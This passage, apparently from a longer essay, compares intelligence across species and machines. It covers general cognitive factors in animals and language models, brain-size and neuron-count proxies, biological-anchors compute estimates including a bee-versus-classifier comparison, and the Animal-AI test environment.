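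A mouse could do well on every test because it is bold or energetic, so in 2006 Matzel's group compared the g scores of 43 mice with 21 other measurements, such as running speed, balance, grip and signs of stress. General activity, physical fitness and direct measures of fear didn't explain g. Mice with high scores did explore more, but anti-anxiety drugs made mice explore more without improving their test scores. Training working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, raised performance across the tests, as one would expect if they draw on a shared ability.

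Dogs have also shown a general factor, though a smaller one. Arden and Adams (2016), in *A general intelligence factor in dogs*, tested 68 border collies on four versions of a detour problem, on following a pointing finger and on choosing the larger of two amounts. Their best model had three narrower factors, for detour time, choice time and correct choices, with a general factor above them. The four factors together explained 68 per cent of the variance, but the general factor explained only 17 per cent. Two of the three narrower factors measure speed, so an eager dog might score well for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) also reports a common factor in dogs, but cautions that it is only a statistical construct until researchers validate it against something else.

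Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, combined 555 correlations between cognitive tasks and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They consider this weak support for general intelligence. At a correlation of 0.185, animals' scores on one task account for only about 3 per cent (0.185 squared) of the variation in their scores on another.

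This is consistent with the mouse results. With six tasks and a correlation of 0.185 between every pair, the formula above gives a first factor that explains 32 per cent of the variance, almost exactly what Galsworthy found. A general factor can therefore explain a third of the variance even when the tasks are barely related. The share of variance sounds more impressive than the correlation because most people don't subtract the 17 per cent that the first factor would explain if the six tasks were unrelated.

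Small samples make this worse. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, cites three earlier studies that each used six tasks. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of tasks in each study, 6, 8 and 12 were below 0.25. Such studies typically have fewer than 20 animals. With 16 animals, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, and chance alone will usually produce a first factor that explains more than a quarter of the variance.

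Poirier's average may also underestimate how closely the abilities themselves are related. Animals have good and bad days, and noise in the scores weakens correlations. If half the variance in each task were noise, an observed correlation of 0.185 would correspond to 0.37 between the underlying abilities. Researchers could measure this noise by testing the same animals repeatedly. Hopkins and colleagues retested 86 chimpanzees on the same battery after two years and found that individual differences remained stable.

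There is probably a modest general factor within several species, and the best evidence that it reflects more than temperament comes from mice. Recent work has looked for such a factor in other animals, including pigeons (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024, *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*). But even a strong factor in every species would not settle the ranking of species.

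### Why differences within a species don't rank species

In this invented example, three rats and three dogs take a maze test and a smell test, both scored out of 10.

| Animal | Maze | Smell |
|---|---|---|
| Rat 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Rat 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Rat 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Dog 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Dog 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Dog 3 | 5 | 9 |

Suppose that scores on maze and smell tests correlate perfectly among rats, and also among dogs, but that rats average 8 on mazes and 4 on smells while dogs average 4 and 8. Neither species is ahead in general, so ranking them still requires choosing how much weight to give each test.

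This can happen because individuals may differ for reasons unrelated to how species came to differ. Old mice have lower g than young mice, and a general factor in rhesus macaques also declined with age. An ageing brain may get worse at everything, which would produce a general factor among monkeys of mixed ages. We couldn't use that factor to judge whether macaques are cleverer than lemurs, because the difference between the two species is not one of age. Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, argues more generally that some of the mechanisms behind individual differences do not appear to be behind species differences.

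Conversely, a single factor may account for differences between species' average scores even if it doesn't account for differences between individuals of the same species. Burkart and colleagues call a general factor between species G, to distinguish it from g, the general factor within a species. To look for G, a researcher treats each species as one subject, so 500 monkeys from five species provide only five data points.

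### Ranking the primates

The strongest evidence for G comes from primates. Deaner and colleagues combined published results for 24 species or groups of species on nine kinds of laboratory problem, such as detours, crossed strings, tool use and reversal learning. Burkart and colleagues report that a single factor correctly predicted 85 per cent of the species rankings, and that the great apes ranked above all other primates. In a 2007 follow-up, Deaner's group found that this ranking was closely related to brain size.

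Other researchers have used behaviour in the wild as well as in captivity. Reader and colleagues counted published reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species, and a single factor explained 65 per cent of the variance. Species that scored high on it also tended to score high on Deaner's factor, which is reassuring because the data are so different. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, analysed similar data for 69 species and found that primates differ most on the abilities most closely tied to the general factor. If scientists spend more time watching chimpanzees than lorises, they will see chimpanzees do more of everything, so analysts have to correct for this before they can infer a common ability from the counts.

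The range of species also matters. Burkart and colleagues point out that a sample running from lemurs to great apes will give a larger general factor than one of 20 close relatives. So a general factor may be good enough to rank a chimpanzee above a lemur but useless for ranking two kinds of macaque.

Herrmann and colleagues got a more complicated result in 2007 when they gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and causes, such as finding a reward after its container had moved or using a noise to work out which container held food. The social tasks covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what somebody else was looking at or trying to do. Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than the orangutans. The children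 did better than both apes on the social tasks.

A single number for each species can't reproduce this pattern, because children and chimpanzees would need the same level of general intelligence to explain the physical tasks, but children would need a higher level to explain the social tasks. Deaner's ranking avoids this conflict only because all nine of his problems were physical. The children may have had an advantage on the social tasks because the experimenters were also human, and a chimpanzee might learn more from another chimpanzee. But it would be strange to remove the social half of the battery for this reason and still call the rest a test of general intelligence.

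Researchers using the same battery have also disagreed about whether g exists among individual chimpanzees. In 2010, Herrmann's group analysed 15 of the tasks and found two factors in chimpanzees and three in children, with no general factor in either. Hopkins and colleagues used 13 of the tasks with 99 chimpanzees and reported a general factor that was about 53 per cent heritable. Part of the difference comes from factor rotation, because Hopkins's results showed g before rotation but appeared not to show it afterwards. Psychologists reliably find g in people, so its absence in the children is also a reason to doubt that this battery was well suited to finding it.

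Direct comparisons of individuals from several species have given less support to G. *A Modular Mind* (Amici and colleagues, 2012) analysed 17 tasks taken by 99 apes and monkeys of seven species and found that the species differed in particular domains. Burkart and colleagues reply that seven species are very few, that some of them probably have similar levels of G, and that individual scores are noisier than species averages. These points may all be true, but they also mean that the evidence for G depends heavily on analyses that pool results from different laboratories, where contextual variables are hardest to control.

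### One evolved ability or many?

Burkart and colleagues think a general ability probably evolved in many animals, but they take seriously the reasons for doubting it. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy. A specialised mechanism, such as a fear of snakes, works quickly and reliably, while an animal that has to figure everything out might learn the wrong thing or die before it learns the right one. It isn't obvious how natural selection could favour a general ability that is slower and uses more energy.

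Burkart and colleagues answer that young animals don't learn alone. An infant that follows its mother and pays attention to what she handles can focus on a few things worth learning about. Copying her also takes practice, so selection for learning from others improves an animal's ability to learn by itself. In chimpanzee communities that use sticks as tools, individuals readily see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. The chimpanzees have learned this, although it looks like an instinct. Burkart and colleagues use the term "secondary module" for a skill that an animal acquires through general learning and then performs automatically.

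The idea is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If an animal is good at one task and bad at another, someone who believes in specialised abilities will see two evolved abilities, while Burkart and colleagues can see one general ability that the animal has practised on only one of the tasks. They suggest checking whether skills vary among individuals and populations with similar genes, because learned abilities should vary with experience, while evolved ones should be much the same throughout a species.

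Researchers who expect abilities to fit each species' way of life point to birds that store food. These birds have excellent memories for places, but this strength does not typically extend to other problems. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Pepperberg, 2020) mentions comparisons in which some bird species excelled at spatial tasks but not at matching to sample.

*Flexibility in Problem Solving and Tool Use* (Auersperg, von Bayern and colleagues, 2011) shows how hard it can be to say which of two clever species is more intelligent. The experimenters put food in a transparent box that a bird could open in four ways: pulling a string, opening a window by a hook, rolling a ball in, or poking with a stick. Once a bird had mastered one way, they blocked it. They tested six kea, which are New Zealand parrots, and five New Caledonian crows, which make and use stick tools in the wild.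 In the first session the kea discovered 2.33 solutions on average and the crows 0.75. All six kea later mastered the string, the window and the ball.

Three crows mastered the stick, but only one kea did. A kea's beak is too curved to hold a stick straight in front of its head, and the successful kea had to steady the stick with his foot. The crows were wary of the box, and one never got as far as the test. The crows would rank first on stick use alone, but the kea would rank first on the number of solutions found in the first session. Auersperg and colleagues attribute much of the difference to exploration and fear of new things. One kea and one crow mastered all four solutions, so both species are capable of each one.

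None of this rules out a general ability, since a bird may have one and still have a beak poorly suited to a particular task. Burkart and colleagues think that animal minds combine general and specialised abilities. Their critics disagree about what the general part is. Buskell and Halina, in *Domains of generality*, argue that the review uses "general intelligence" in several senses that are not equivalent. For instance, a species could show a positive correlation between performance on different tasks without being able to reason about new problems, or the reverse.

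This dispute matters little yet for rats and dogs, because nobody has given a broad battery of tests to enough species of rodents and carnivores to find out whether a single factor would rank them, let alone where rats and dogs would fall. The comparisons between species that Burkart and colleagues reviewed covered only primates and birds. A well-known study of self-control in 36 species covers a wider range of animals but only one ability.

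### General factors in language models

Language models are much easier to test than mice. A researcher can give hundreds of models the same benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and analyse the scores in the same way, with each model as one subject. Ilić and Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 models and 12 tests, and found positive correlations among the test scores and evidence of a general factor. Burnell and colleagues had analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in 2023 and preferred three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. As with the chimpanzees, the number of abilities found depends partly on the tests chosen and the method of analysis.

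The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that each model m has a single capability C(m), and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D(b) and a slope a(b), which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(b) × (C(m) − D(b)))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch estimates the capabilities and difficulties together from published scores. Epoch can still compare two models that have never taken the same benchmark if other models' scores link their benchmarks. This is useful because old benchmarks become too easy and developers stop reporting them.

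The index is built on the assumption that there is a general factor, so it can't also be evidence for one. If one model is better at programming and another at geography, the formula still gives each a single capability score and treats the remaining differences as error. The worse the formula fits, the more information is lost. Even an excellent fit would hold only for the kinds of problems in the benchmarks, just as Deaner's ranking of primates holds only for physical problems.

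A good fit also wouldn't show that the models have a common ability. Large supermarkets sell more kinds of cheese and more kinds of batteries than small ones. Across a thousand shops, the two numbers will correlate strongly, and a factor analysis will find a general factor of "shop quality". But they correlate because both depend on floor space, not because stocking cheese helps a shop stock batteries.

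Differences in training can make AI models' scores on different tests correlate even without a general ability. Developers who spend more on training usually give a model more legal text, computer code and mathematics at once, and they tend to use similar methods and sources. Even if legal knowledge came only from the legal text and programming skill only from the code, with no overlap, models with more training would do better on both. Many publicly available models are also modified versions of the same few originals, so hundreds of models may amount to far fewer independent subjects.

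To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could compare models that had the same amount of training but different mixtures of text. If the amount of training is the only reason that ability in law correlates with ability in programming, the correlation should disappear, or become negative because more legal text would leave less room for code. She could also train one model further on programming alone and see whether its answers to legal questions improve. This second test resembles the working-memory experiment with mice, where training one ability raised performance on the other tasks.

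Even if language models share a common ability, that would not put them on a scale with animals. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that g describes a population and doesn't measure how general any one member is. Adding a few hundred chess programs to the language models would change the correlations without making any language model more or less capable. To add rats, a researcher would need tasks that both rats and language models can attempt, which Epoch's benchmarks don't provide.

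## Can brain size, neuron counts or computing power replace behavioural tests?

Rats and language models have almost no tests in common, but we can weigh a rat's brain and count the operations a computer performs. If a physical measurement tracked ability closely enough, it could replace the tests, and we could define "rat level" by hardware alone. Biologists were looking for such a measurement in animals long before there were machines to compare them with.

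### Brain weight, with and without the body

Brain weight puts some animals in a sensible order of intelligence, but not all. A rat's brain weighs about 2 grams, a cat's about 35 and a dog's between 50 and 150, while *One Health, Two Species* gives 1,200 to 1,400 grams for an adult human. But *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues, 2017) reports a brown bear brain of 315 grams, well above the range for dogs, and elephants and large whales have heavier brains than people do. A big animal has more skin to feel with and more muscle to control, so part of its brain presumably handles its larger body and doesn't add to its intelligence.

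Dividing brain mass by body mass overcorrects for body size. The brain makes up about one fortieth of body mass in both humans and mice, and a larger share in small birds.

The American psychologist Harry Jerison developed a compromise around 1970, the encephalization quotient (EQ):

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)),

with both masses in grams. The bottom of the fraction is the brain mass expected of a typical mammal of that size, so an average mammal scores 1. The exponent of 2/3 makes sense if the brain tissue that serves the body grows in proportion to the body's surface. An animal that doubles in every dimension has eight times the mass and four times the surface, and 8^(2/3) is 4. On this view, any brain tissue above the expected amount is available for intelligence.

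An adult laboratory rat weighs about 300 grams and has a brain of about 2 grams. Its expected brain mass is 0.12 × 300^(2/3), or 5.4 grams, so its EQ is 2 / 5.4, or 0.37. *Pravidla buněčného škálování mozku u psů*, a master's thesis from Prague (Salajková, 2020), reports body and brain masses for eight dog breeds. The table applies Jerison's formula to four of these breeds and to the cat in Jardim-Messeder's study.

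| Animal | Body | Brain | Brain as share of body | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 300 g | 2 g | 1/150 | 0.37 |
| Cat | 4.5 kg | 34.9 g | 1/129 | 1.07 |
| Chihuahua | 4 kg | 52.1 g | 1/77 | 1.72 |
| Beagle | 12.3 kg | 88 g | 1/140 | 1.38 |
| Chow chow | 26 kg | 69.2 g | 1/376 | 0.66 |
| Komondor | 48.4 kg | 149.3 g | 1/324 | 0.94 |

The rat has a higher brain-to-body ratio than the komondor, a large Hungarian sheepdog, but a lower one than the Chihuahua. The encephalization quotient (EQ) does at least place the rat below all the dogs. But while the usual EQ given for dogs is about 1.2, breeds range from 0.66 to 1.72, with the cat in the middle of that range, and the chow chow's EQ is closer to the rat's than to the Chihuahua's. I doubt that anyone who has met these breeds would rank their intelligence this way.

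Small dogs score high because brain mass varies much less between breeds than Jerison's formula predicts. According to *Using Bronson Equation to Accurately Predict the Dog Brain Weight*, a dog's brain weight is proportional to its body weight to the power 0.27. Jerison's formula divides brain weight by body weight to the power 0.67, so a dog's EQ is proportional to its body weight to the power −0.40. A dog ten times as heavy as another should have an EQ only 40 per cent as high. If the beagle in the table overate and reached 16 kilograms, its EQ would drop from 1.38 to 1.15 without any change in its brain.

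Other formulas use different constants and produce different rankings. One formula in *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization* ranks the German shepherd, with a score of 3.1, above the papillon, a toy breed that scores no more than 1.2.

Behavioural evidence doesn't settle which correction is best. In Deaner's comparison of primates, described earlier, absolute brain size predicted the ranking and EQ did not. But the review *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites a comparison of 39 carnivore species in which relative brain size predicted success at solving a problem. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, neither measure predicted how well six species did on a social task.

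### Counting neurons

Two brains of the same weight can contain very different numbers of neurons, the cells that carry the brain's signals. Counting them used to be slow and unreliable. In 2005, the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a quicker method, the isotropic fractionator. The researcher dissolves a piece of brain in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. She shakes the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, stains them, counts those in a tiny measured volume under a microscope, and uses that count to calculate the total. A second stain that marks only neurons shows what fraction of the nuclei came from neurons.

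Most researchers who use neuron counts as a proxy for intelligence look at the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of a mammal's brain, or at the pallium, its counterpart in birds. The cat and dog counts below come from Jardim-Messeder and colleagues, the rat counts from Herculano-Houzel's group, the raven count from Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), and the human counts from the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) gives the whale figure.

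| Animal | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | 200 million | 31 million |
| Cat | 1.2 billion | 250 million |
| Dog | 2.3 billion | 528 million |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | – | 37 billion (disputed) |

The choice between the two columns matters a lot for some species. The brown bear has 9.6 billion neurons in its whole brain, about four times as many as the dog, but 97 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The bear's cortex has 251 million neurons, the same as the cat's, although the bear's cortex weighs nine times as much. *In a tally of nerve cells in the outer wrinkles*, in Science News, quotes Herculano-Houzel as saying that the bear is "flat out missing 80 percent of the neurons" one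 would expect. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues suspect that large carnivores can't catch enough food to support both a huge body and a cortex with many neurons.

Ranking the animals by neurons in the cortex gives the order rat, cat, dog, which many people would find about right. The counts are shaky, though. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues had only one cat and two dogs. One of the dogs, a 32-kilogram golden retriever, had 2.6 billion neurons in its whole brain. Salajková used the same method on a Hungarian vizsla of almost the same weight and got 4.39 billion. Either dogs of the same size can differ by about 70 per cent, or the two laboratories' measurements differ by that much. In each of three human studies that *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes, some people had about twice as many cortical neurons as others, or more. A heavier brain doesn't guarantee more neurons within a species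 either, as *When larger brains do not have more neurons* reports from a study of 19 mice.

Neuron counts at least give more sensible comparisons between dog breeds than EQ does. The komondor in Salajková's study weighed 12 times as much as the Chihuahua and had a brain nearly three times as heavy, but it had only 1.6 times as many neurons, because small breeds have more densely packed neurons.

Birds pack neurons even more densely. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, less than half as much as a cat's, but its pallium has nearly five times as many neurons as the cat's cortex. The raven therefore ranks below the cat by brain weight but above the dog by number of these neurons. The neuron ranking fits what ravens can do rather better, which is one reason neuron counts have become popular. But the neurons are arranged in clusters in a bird's pallium and mostly in six layers in a mammal's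 cortex, and it isn't obvious that a neuron contributes as much to intelligence in one as in the other.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to check this with a survey. They described the behaviour of two parrots and two monkeys in the wild, leaving out details that would identify the animals. The grey parrot and the owl monkey each have about 1.5 billion neurons, and the blue-and-yellow macaw and the squirrel monkey each have just over 3 billion. The 83 participants judged the two animals with more neurons to behave more intelligently overall, mainly because those animals used tools. They did not favour either birds or monkeys. This is consistent with a neuron contributing about as much to intelligence in both groups, but the evidence is very weak. Amateurs rated written summaries of four animals, and scientists have watched some of these animals much more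 closely than others.

### The whale that may have more neurons than people

Mortensen and colleagues used stereology, an older method in which researchers count cells in a systematic sample of thin slices and extrapolate to the whole structure. They concluded that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has more neurons in its neocortex than any other mammal yet studied, including humans. If that is right and the number of cortical neurons measures intelligence, pilot whales score more than twice as high as humans.

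*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* disputes the figure. Whales are close relatives of hoofed mammals such as pigs and giraffes, whose large cortices contain relatively few neurons. In *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, the same research group worked out how the number of neurons grows with cortex size in those animals, then applied the rule to the short-finned pilot whale. The rule predicted about 3 billion neurons, less than a tenth of the number that Mortensen and colleagues reported for that whale's close relative.

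I am inclined to trust neither number very far. The low one is extrapolated from other species, and the high one, though an actual count, seems inconsistent with what is known about the whale's relatives. The two methods have usually agreed much better than this, and studies of the human cortex using one or the other gave averages between 10 and 21 billion neurons.

The minke whale paper also points out, correctly, that the high figure would undermine the hypothesis that cortical neuron counts predict cognitive ability. But that is not a reason to reject the figure. Someone who accepts neuron counts only when they rank humans first is ranking animals by a prior opinion of their intelligence, and the counts add no information.

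### Self-control in 36 species

*The comparative science of "self-control"* describes the largest direct test of brain size against behaviour, a 2014 study in which MacLean and colleagues gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In the first, the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly found food in one place, then watched the experimenter move it to another. The animal failed if it searched the old place. In the second, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the visible food and bumped into the wall.

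Absolute brain volume predicted the species' scores better than any other measure MacLean and colleagues tried, including brain volume relative to body size. The size of a species' social groups was not a strong predictor. Brain volume therefore seems usable as a physical proxy, since a researcher who knew only an animal's brain volume could make a fair guess at its score.

However, the guess would be fair mainly for monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reports that the relationship was significant in those animals (p < 0.01) but not in other mammals (p = 0.71), so brain size explained little or nothing about the difference between, say, a dog and a rodent. It also reports that monkeys and apes were the only group to do better than chance in the A-not-B task, but this analysis included only three bird species and one rodent species, and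 a single species can't show much about rodents.

Brain size is a less reliable guide when birds are compared with primates. The original study included few birds, so Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave the cylinder task to three members of the crow family. They report in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* that these birds did as well as great apes. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that bigger-brained birds did better than smaller-brained ones, although birds as a group matched primates with much larger brains. Brain size therefore predicts scores within each group, but the same size corresponds to different scores in birds and primates. Birds' densely packed neurons don't explain this, because a jackdaw has just under a billion neurons in its whole brain and a chimpanzee has about 28 billion.

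The cylinder task may also measure something narrower than self-control. Psychologists often use that term for the ability to turn down a small reward now to get a bigger one later, but the cylinder requires only that the animal hold back one useless movement. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* asks whether the task is instead a poor measure of it. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a bigger reward, so it would be odd to call them impulsive for bumping into a transparent wall. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports good scores on the same task from a small songbird.

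In dogs, an apparent effect of brain size may have another cause. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* cites a study in which larger-brained breeds were better at holding back an action. But in *Breed differences in social cognition, inhibitory control, and spatial problem-solving ability*, the border collie and the Australian shepherd were among the best at the cylinder task, though neither is a giant breed. Both are herding dogs, which have to chase sheep without biting them, so breeders may have selected for restraint.

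### Biological anchors

For machines, the corresponding idea is that a model that uses as much computation as a brain should have roughly the same abilities. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Ajeya Cotra used this idea to estimate when AI might transform the world. The approach is known as biological anchors because it uses the brain as a reference point, or anchor, for estimating how much computation a machine would need.

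Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Since neurons don't add decimals, Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do what the human brain can do, and arrived at a range of 10^13 to 10^17. Cotra then assumed that a model able to transform the economy would need roughly this much to run. As evidence that brains and machines are comparable, she mentioned that image-recognition models seemed about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of computation.

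One reason to doubt comparisons of computing power is that efficiency depends on the task. An adult takes a couple of seconds to add two six-digit numbers. In that time the brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations, by Carlsmith's central estimate, while a computer can add the numbers in one operation. This doesn't show that a pocket calculator is more intelligent than a person. The comparison is informative only for a task that neither the brain nor the computer was built to do unusually well or badly, and such tasks aren't easy to find.

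### Bees against image classifiers

Eleni Shor, writing as guicost on the forum LessWrong, tested Cotra's remark about bees during an internship at Open Philanthropy. Shor chose few-shot image classification, in which the subject sees one or a few examples of each category and then has to sort new pictures. Researchers had already tested both bees and machines on such tasks.

The bees came from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee flew into a maze and saw a sample picture of a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem or a landscape. Further on, it saw four pictures and had to land on the one that matched to reach sugar water. Bees first spent three days learning to find an exact match, with about 80 rewarded visits each. Then the pictures changed, and the correct one was in the same category as the sample. The bees chose correctly about 60 per cent of the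 time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, although nobody had trained them to use categories.

Shor looked for a machine-learning model that worked with pictures about as blurry as those the bees saw. The pictures in the maze would have looked to a bee like images of about 20 by 20 pixels, and a standard machine-learning test uses images of 32 by 32. That test has five categories and the bees had four, so Shor calculated that the bees would have scored about 55 per cent with five. The best models on the list scored about 90 per cent, but Shor picked the worst, which scored 72.8 per cent, because its accuracy was closest to the bees'.

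That model needs about 2 × 10^7 FLOP to classify a picture. The bee is harder. Following Carlsmith's method, Shor added the operations needed to imitate the signals between neurons to those needed to work out when each neuron fires:

synapses × signals per second × FLOP per signal + neurons × FLOP per second per neuron.

A synapse is a connection between two neurons. With a billion synapses and a million neurons, the central estimates give

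10^9 × 0.3 × 10 + 10^6 × 10^4 = 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP per second.

Shor counted about a third of this, because a third of the bee's neurons are in the regions mostly responsible for learning and vision. Shor also guessed that a bee takes five seconds to decide. Together, these assumptions give 2 × 10^10 FLOP per picture, a thousand times as much as the model uses.

This gap is extremely uncertain. Carlsmith's ranges run from 0.1 to 1 signal per second, from 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, and from 100 to a million FLOP per second for each neuron. The bee uses about 17 times as much computation as the model if every value is at the bottom of its range, and about 90,000 times as much if every value is at the top. The five seconds are also a guess, and a bee that decides in one second would use a fifth as much. Shor thought the result broadly supported biological anchors because a thousandfold gap is not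 large compared with these uncertainties. That seems generous to me, because so many different results would have counted as support that this was not a hard test.

The comments under the post mostly argue that the comparison was unfair to the bee. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that a bee also uses its eyes to detect movement and judge distance, while the model only classifies, and that bees would probably cope better with very different kinds of picture. He also suggested that a bee might recognise the right picture 90 per cent of the time but go to it only 60 per cent of the time because it sometimes wants to do other things. There is some evidence for something of this sort, since the bees scored only about 60 per cent even when the correct picture was identical to the sample, so something other than difficulty with categories was holding them back. Shor blamed the small size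 of the pictures. Shah guessed that a fair comparison would shrink the gap by a factor of about 50, to 20.

Another commenter objected that Shor had counted only the computation the model uses to classify a picture, whereas most of the computation goes into training it. Others argued that the gap should be wider, because engineers can often cut a network's computation by a factor of ten, with little loss of accuracy, by storing its numbers less precisely or dropping those close to zero. The model's figure therefore depends on how hard its designers tried to reduce it, while a bee's brain can't be reduced in the same way.

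Shor acknowledged most of these problems and added that bees seem to learn from far fewer examples. It is hard to know how much of this is learning, since evolution may have given bees a head start with flowers and stems. But the bees did no better with flowers than with landscapes, which suggests the head start was small.

When Shor put the gap of a thousand, which depends on a single guess about bees, into Cotra's forecasting model, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor recommended a smaller change, to 2045.

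### Why a parameter is not a synapse

A simpler comparison is between the number of synapses in a brain and the number of parameters in a neural network. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them set how strongly one unit of the network affects another, which makes them seem similar to synapses. A rat has about 450 billion synapses. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each word or piece of a word, so whether it ranks above the rat or far below it depends on which number is used.

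In image classifiers, by contrast, one parameter can correspond to many synapses. These networks typically slide the same small filter across the whole picture. If a filter has nine parameters and the network applies it at a thousand positions, those nine parameters define 9,000 connections. A brain can't share a synapse between distant places, so it has to grow a separate one for each.

A synapse also does more than multiply. The strength of its signal can depend on how recently it was last active, and signals may affect a neuron differently when they arrive together than when they arrive a moment apart. One commenter on Shor's post cited a study that found that imitating a single cortical neuron in detail took an artificial network of five to eight layers, with 256 units in each layer for the best results. Even a plain network of that size has hundreds of thousands of parameters, while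 a cortical neuron has thousands of synapses. This doesn't prove that the brain gets that much useful computation from each neuron, because much of the detail may not affect behaviour. Nobody yet knows which details matter, which is the main reason Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain covers a factor of ten thousand.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into making a model. For a language model it is roughly

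6 × parameters × words or word pieces in the training text.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion word pieces, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The nearest equivalent for an animal is everything its brain computes in its lifetime. By the method Shor used for bees, a rat's brain performs about 3.4 × 10^12 FLOP per second, or 2 × 10^20 FLOP over a two-year life. GPT-3's training took about 1,500 times as much computation. Even if every uncertain value is at the top of its range, it took 20 times as much.

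On this measure, language models had overtaken the rat by 2020 at the latest, and the uncertainty about brains is too small to change that. Yet GPT-3 could not see, move or navigate. A fair objection is that the measure counts only the rat's own two years of life and leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped its brain. But including evolution would mean estimating the computation done by the rat's ancestors, and the result would depend mostly on which ancestors and which parts of their lives were counted.

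Training compute is more useful for comparing similar models. When developers train a series of language models in the same way on the same kind of text, the models trained with more compute reliably predict text better, much as monkeys with bigger brains tend to do better at the cylinder task. The relationship weakens when the models differ in design or training material. A better training method can produce the same scores with less compute, and a model trained on protein structures with 10^23 FLOP will not learn to write an essay or find food in a maze.

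## How do machines perform on tests made for animals?

Researchers can put a machine in a maze to test whether it finds food, which they can't determine from neuron counts or computing power. Most of these experiments use simulated mazes, and some use mazes made of typed characters. By 2026, the best systems were scoring about as well as rats or mice on several such tests, although comparing the scores is harder than it looks.

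### The Animal-AI Environment

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulated laboratory for giving AI systems the kinds of test that psychologists give animals. The program being tested, called an agent, controls a ball in a fenced square arena 40 times as wide as the ball. The agent sees through one camera and can roll forwards and backwards and turn. Green balls stand for food, and touching a red zone ends the trial with a penalty. The experimenter can add walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes, or turn off the lights while an object moves.

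When the Animal-AI Olympics competition was held in 2019, developers usually tested game-playing programs on the levels the programs had practised, or on very similar ones. A psychologist testing whether a rat could find its way through an unfamiliar maze would consider that a flaw, because practice in similar mazes could explain the result. The competition's organisers therefore kept their tests secret. According to GoodAI's *Animal olympics results*, entrants knew only the names of the ten categories, a brief description of each, and their own agents' scores. They could train their agents in the arena however they liked. This was reasonable because a new program, unlike a rat, has never walked round a wall or pushed a box.

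The organisers later published the tests, which consist of 300 tasks in three versions each, or 900 in all. The easiest level has food in an open arena. In one of the harder tasks, the agent sees a piece of food, then the lights go out while the food rolls behind a wall. In another, pushing one block knocks the food into a red zone, while pushing a different block gets it out safely. The tests also include a radial maze with food at the end of all eight arms.

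A second paper with the same main title, *The Animal-AI Environment* by Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), compares the two best agents from 2019 with 59 children aged six to ten, who each played four tasks from every level. The winning agent was trained for 70 million steps. The children did significantly better overall, but the two agents did better at fetching food in the open and about as well at choosing between rewards. The levels on hidden objects, number and causes were hard for the children too, so an agent could fail many of these tasks without doing much worse than a child.

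Voudouris and colleagues also tested Dreamer-v3, a newer program that learns by trial and error while building a model of its surroundings. They trained it on one version of each of the 300 tasks, then tested it on all three versions. Dreamer-v3 had therefore practised a third of the test, an advantage the 2019 entrants didn't have, but it would still have placed only 25th out of 64. An untrained program that followed a few handwritten rules, such as heading for food when it detected some and moving diagonally when it got stuck, would have placed 27th. Programs that differ greatly in what they can learn can evidently get similar overall scores.

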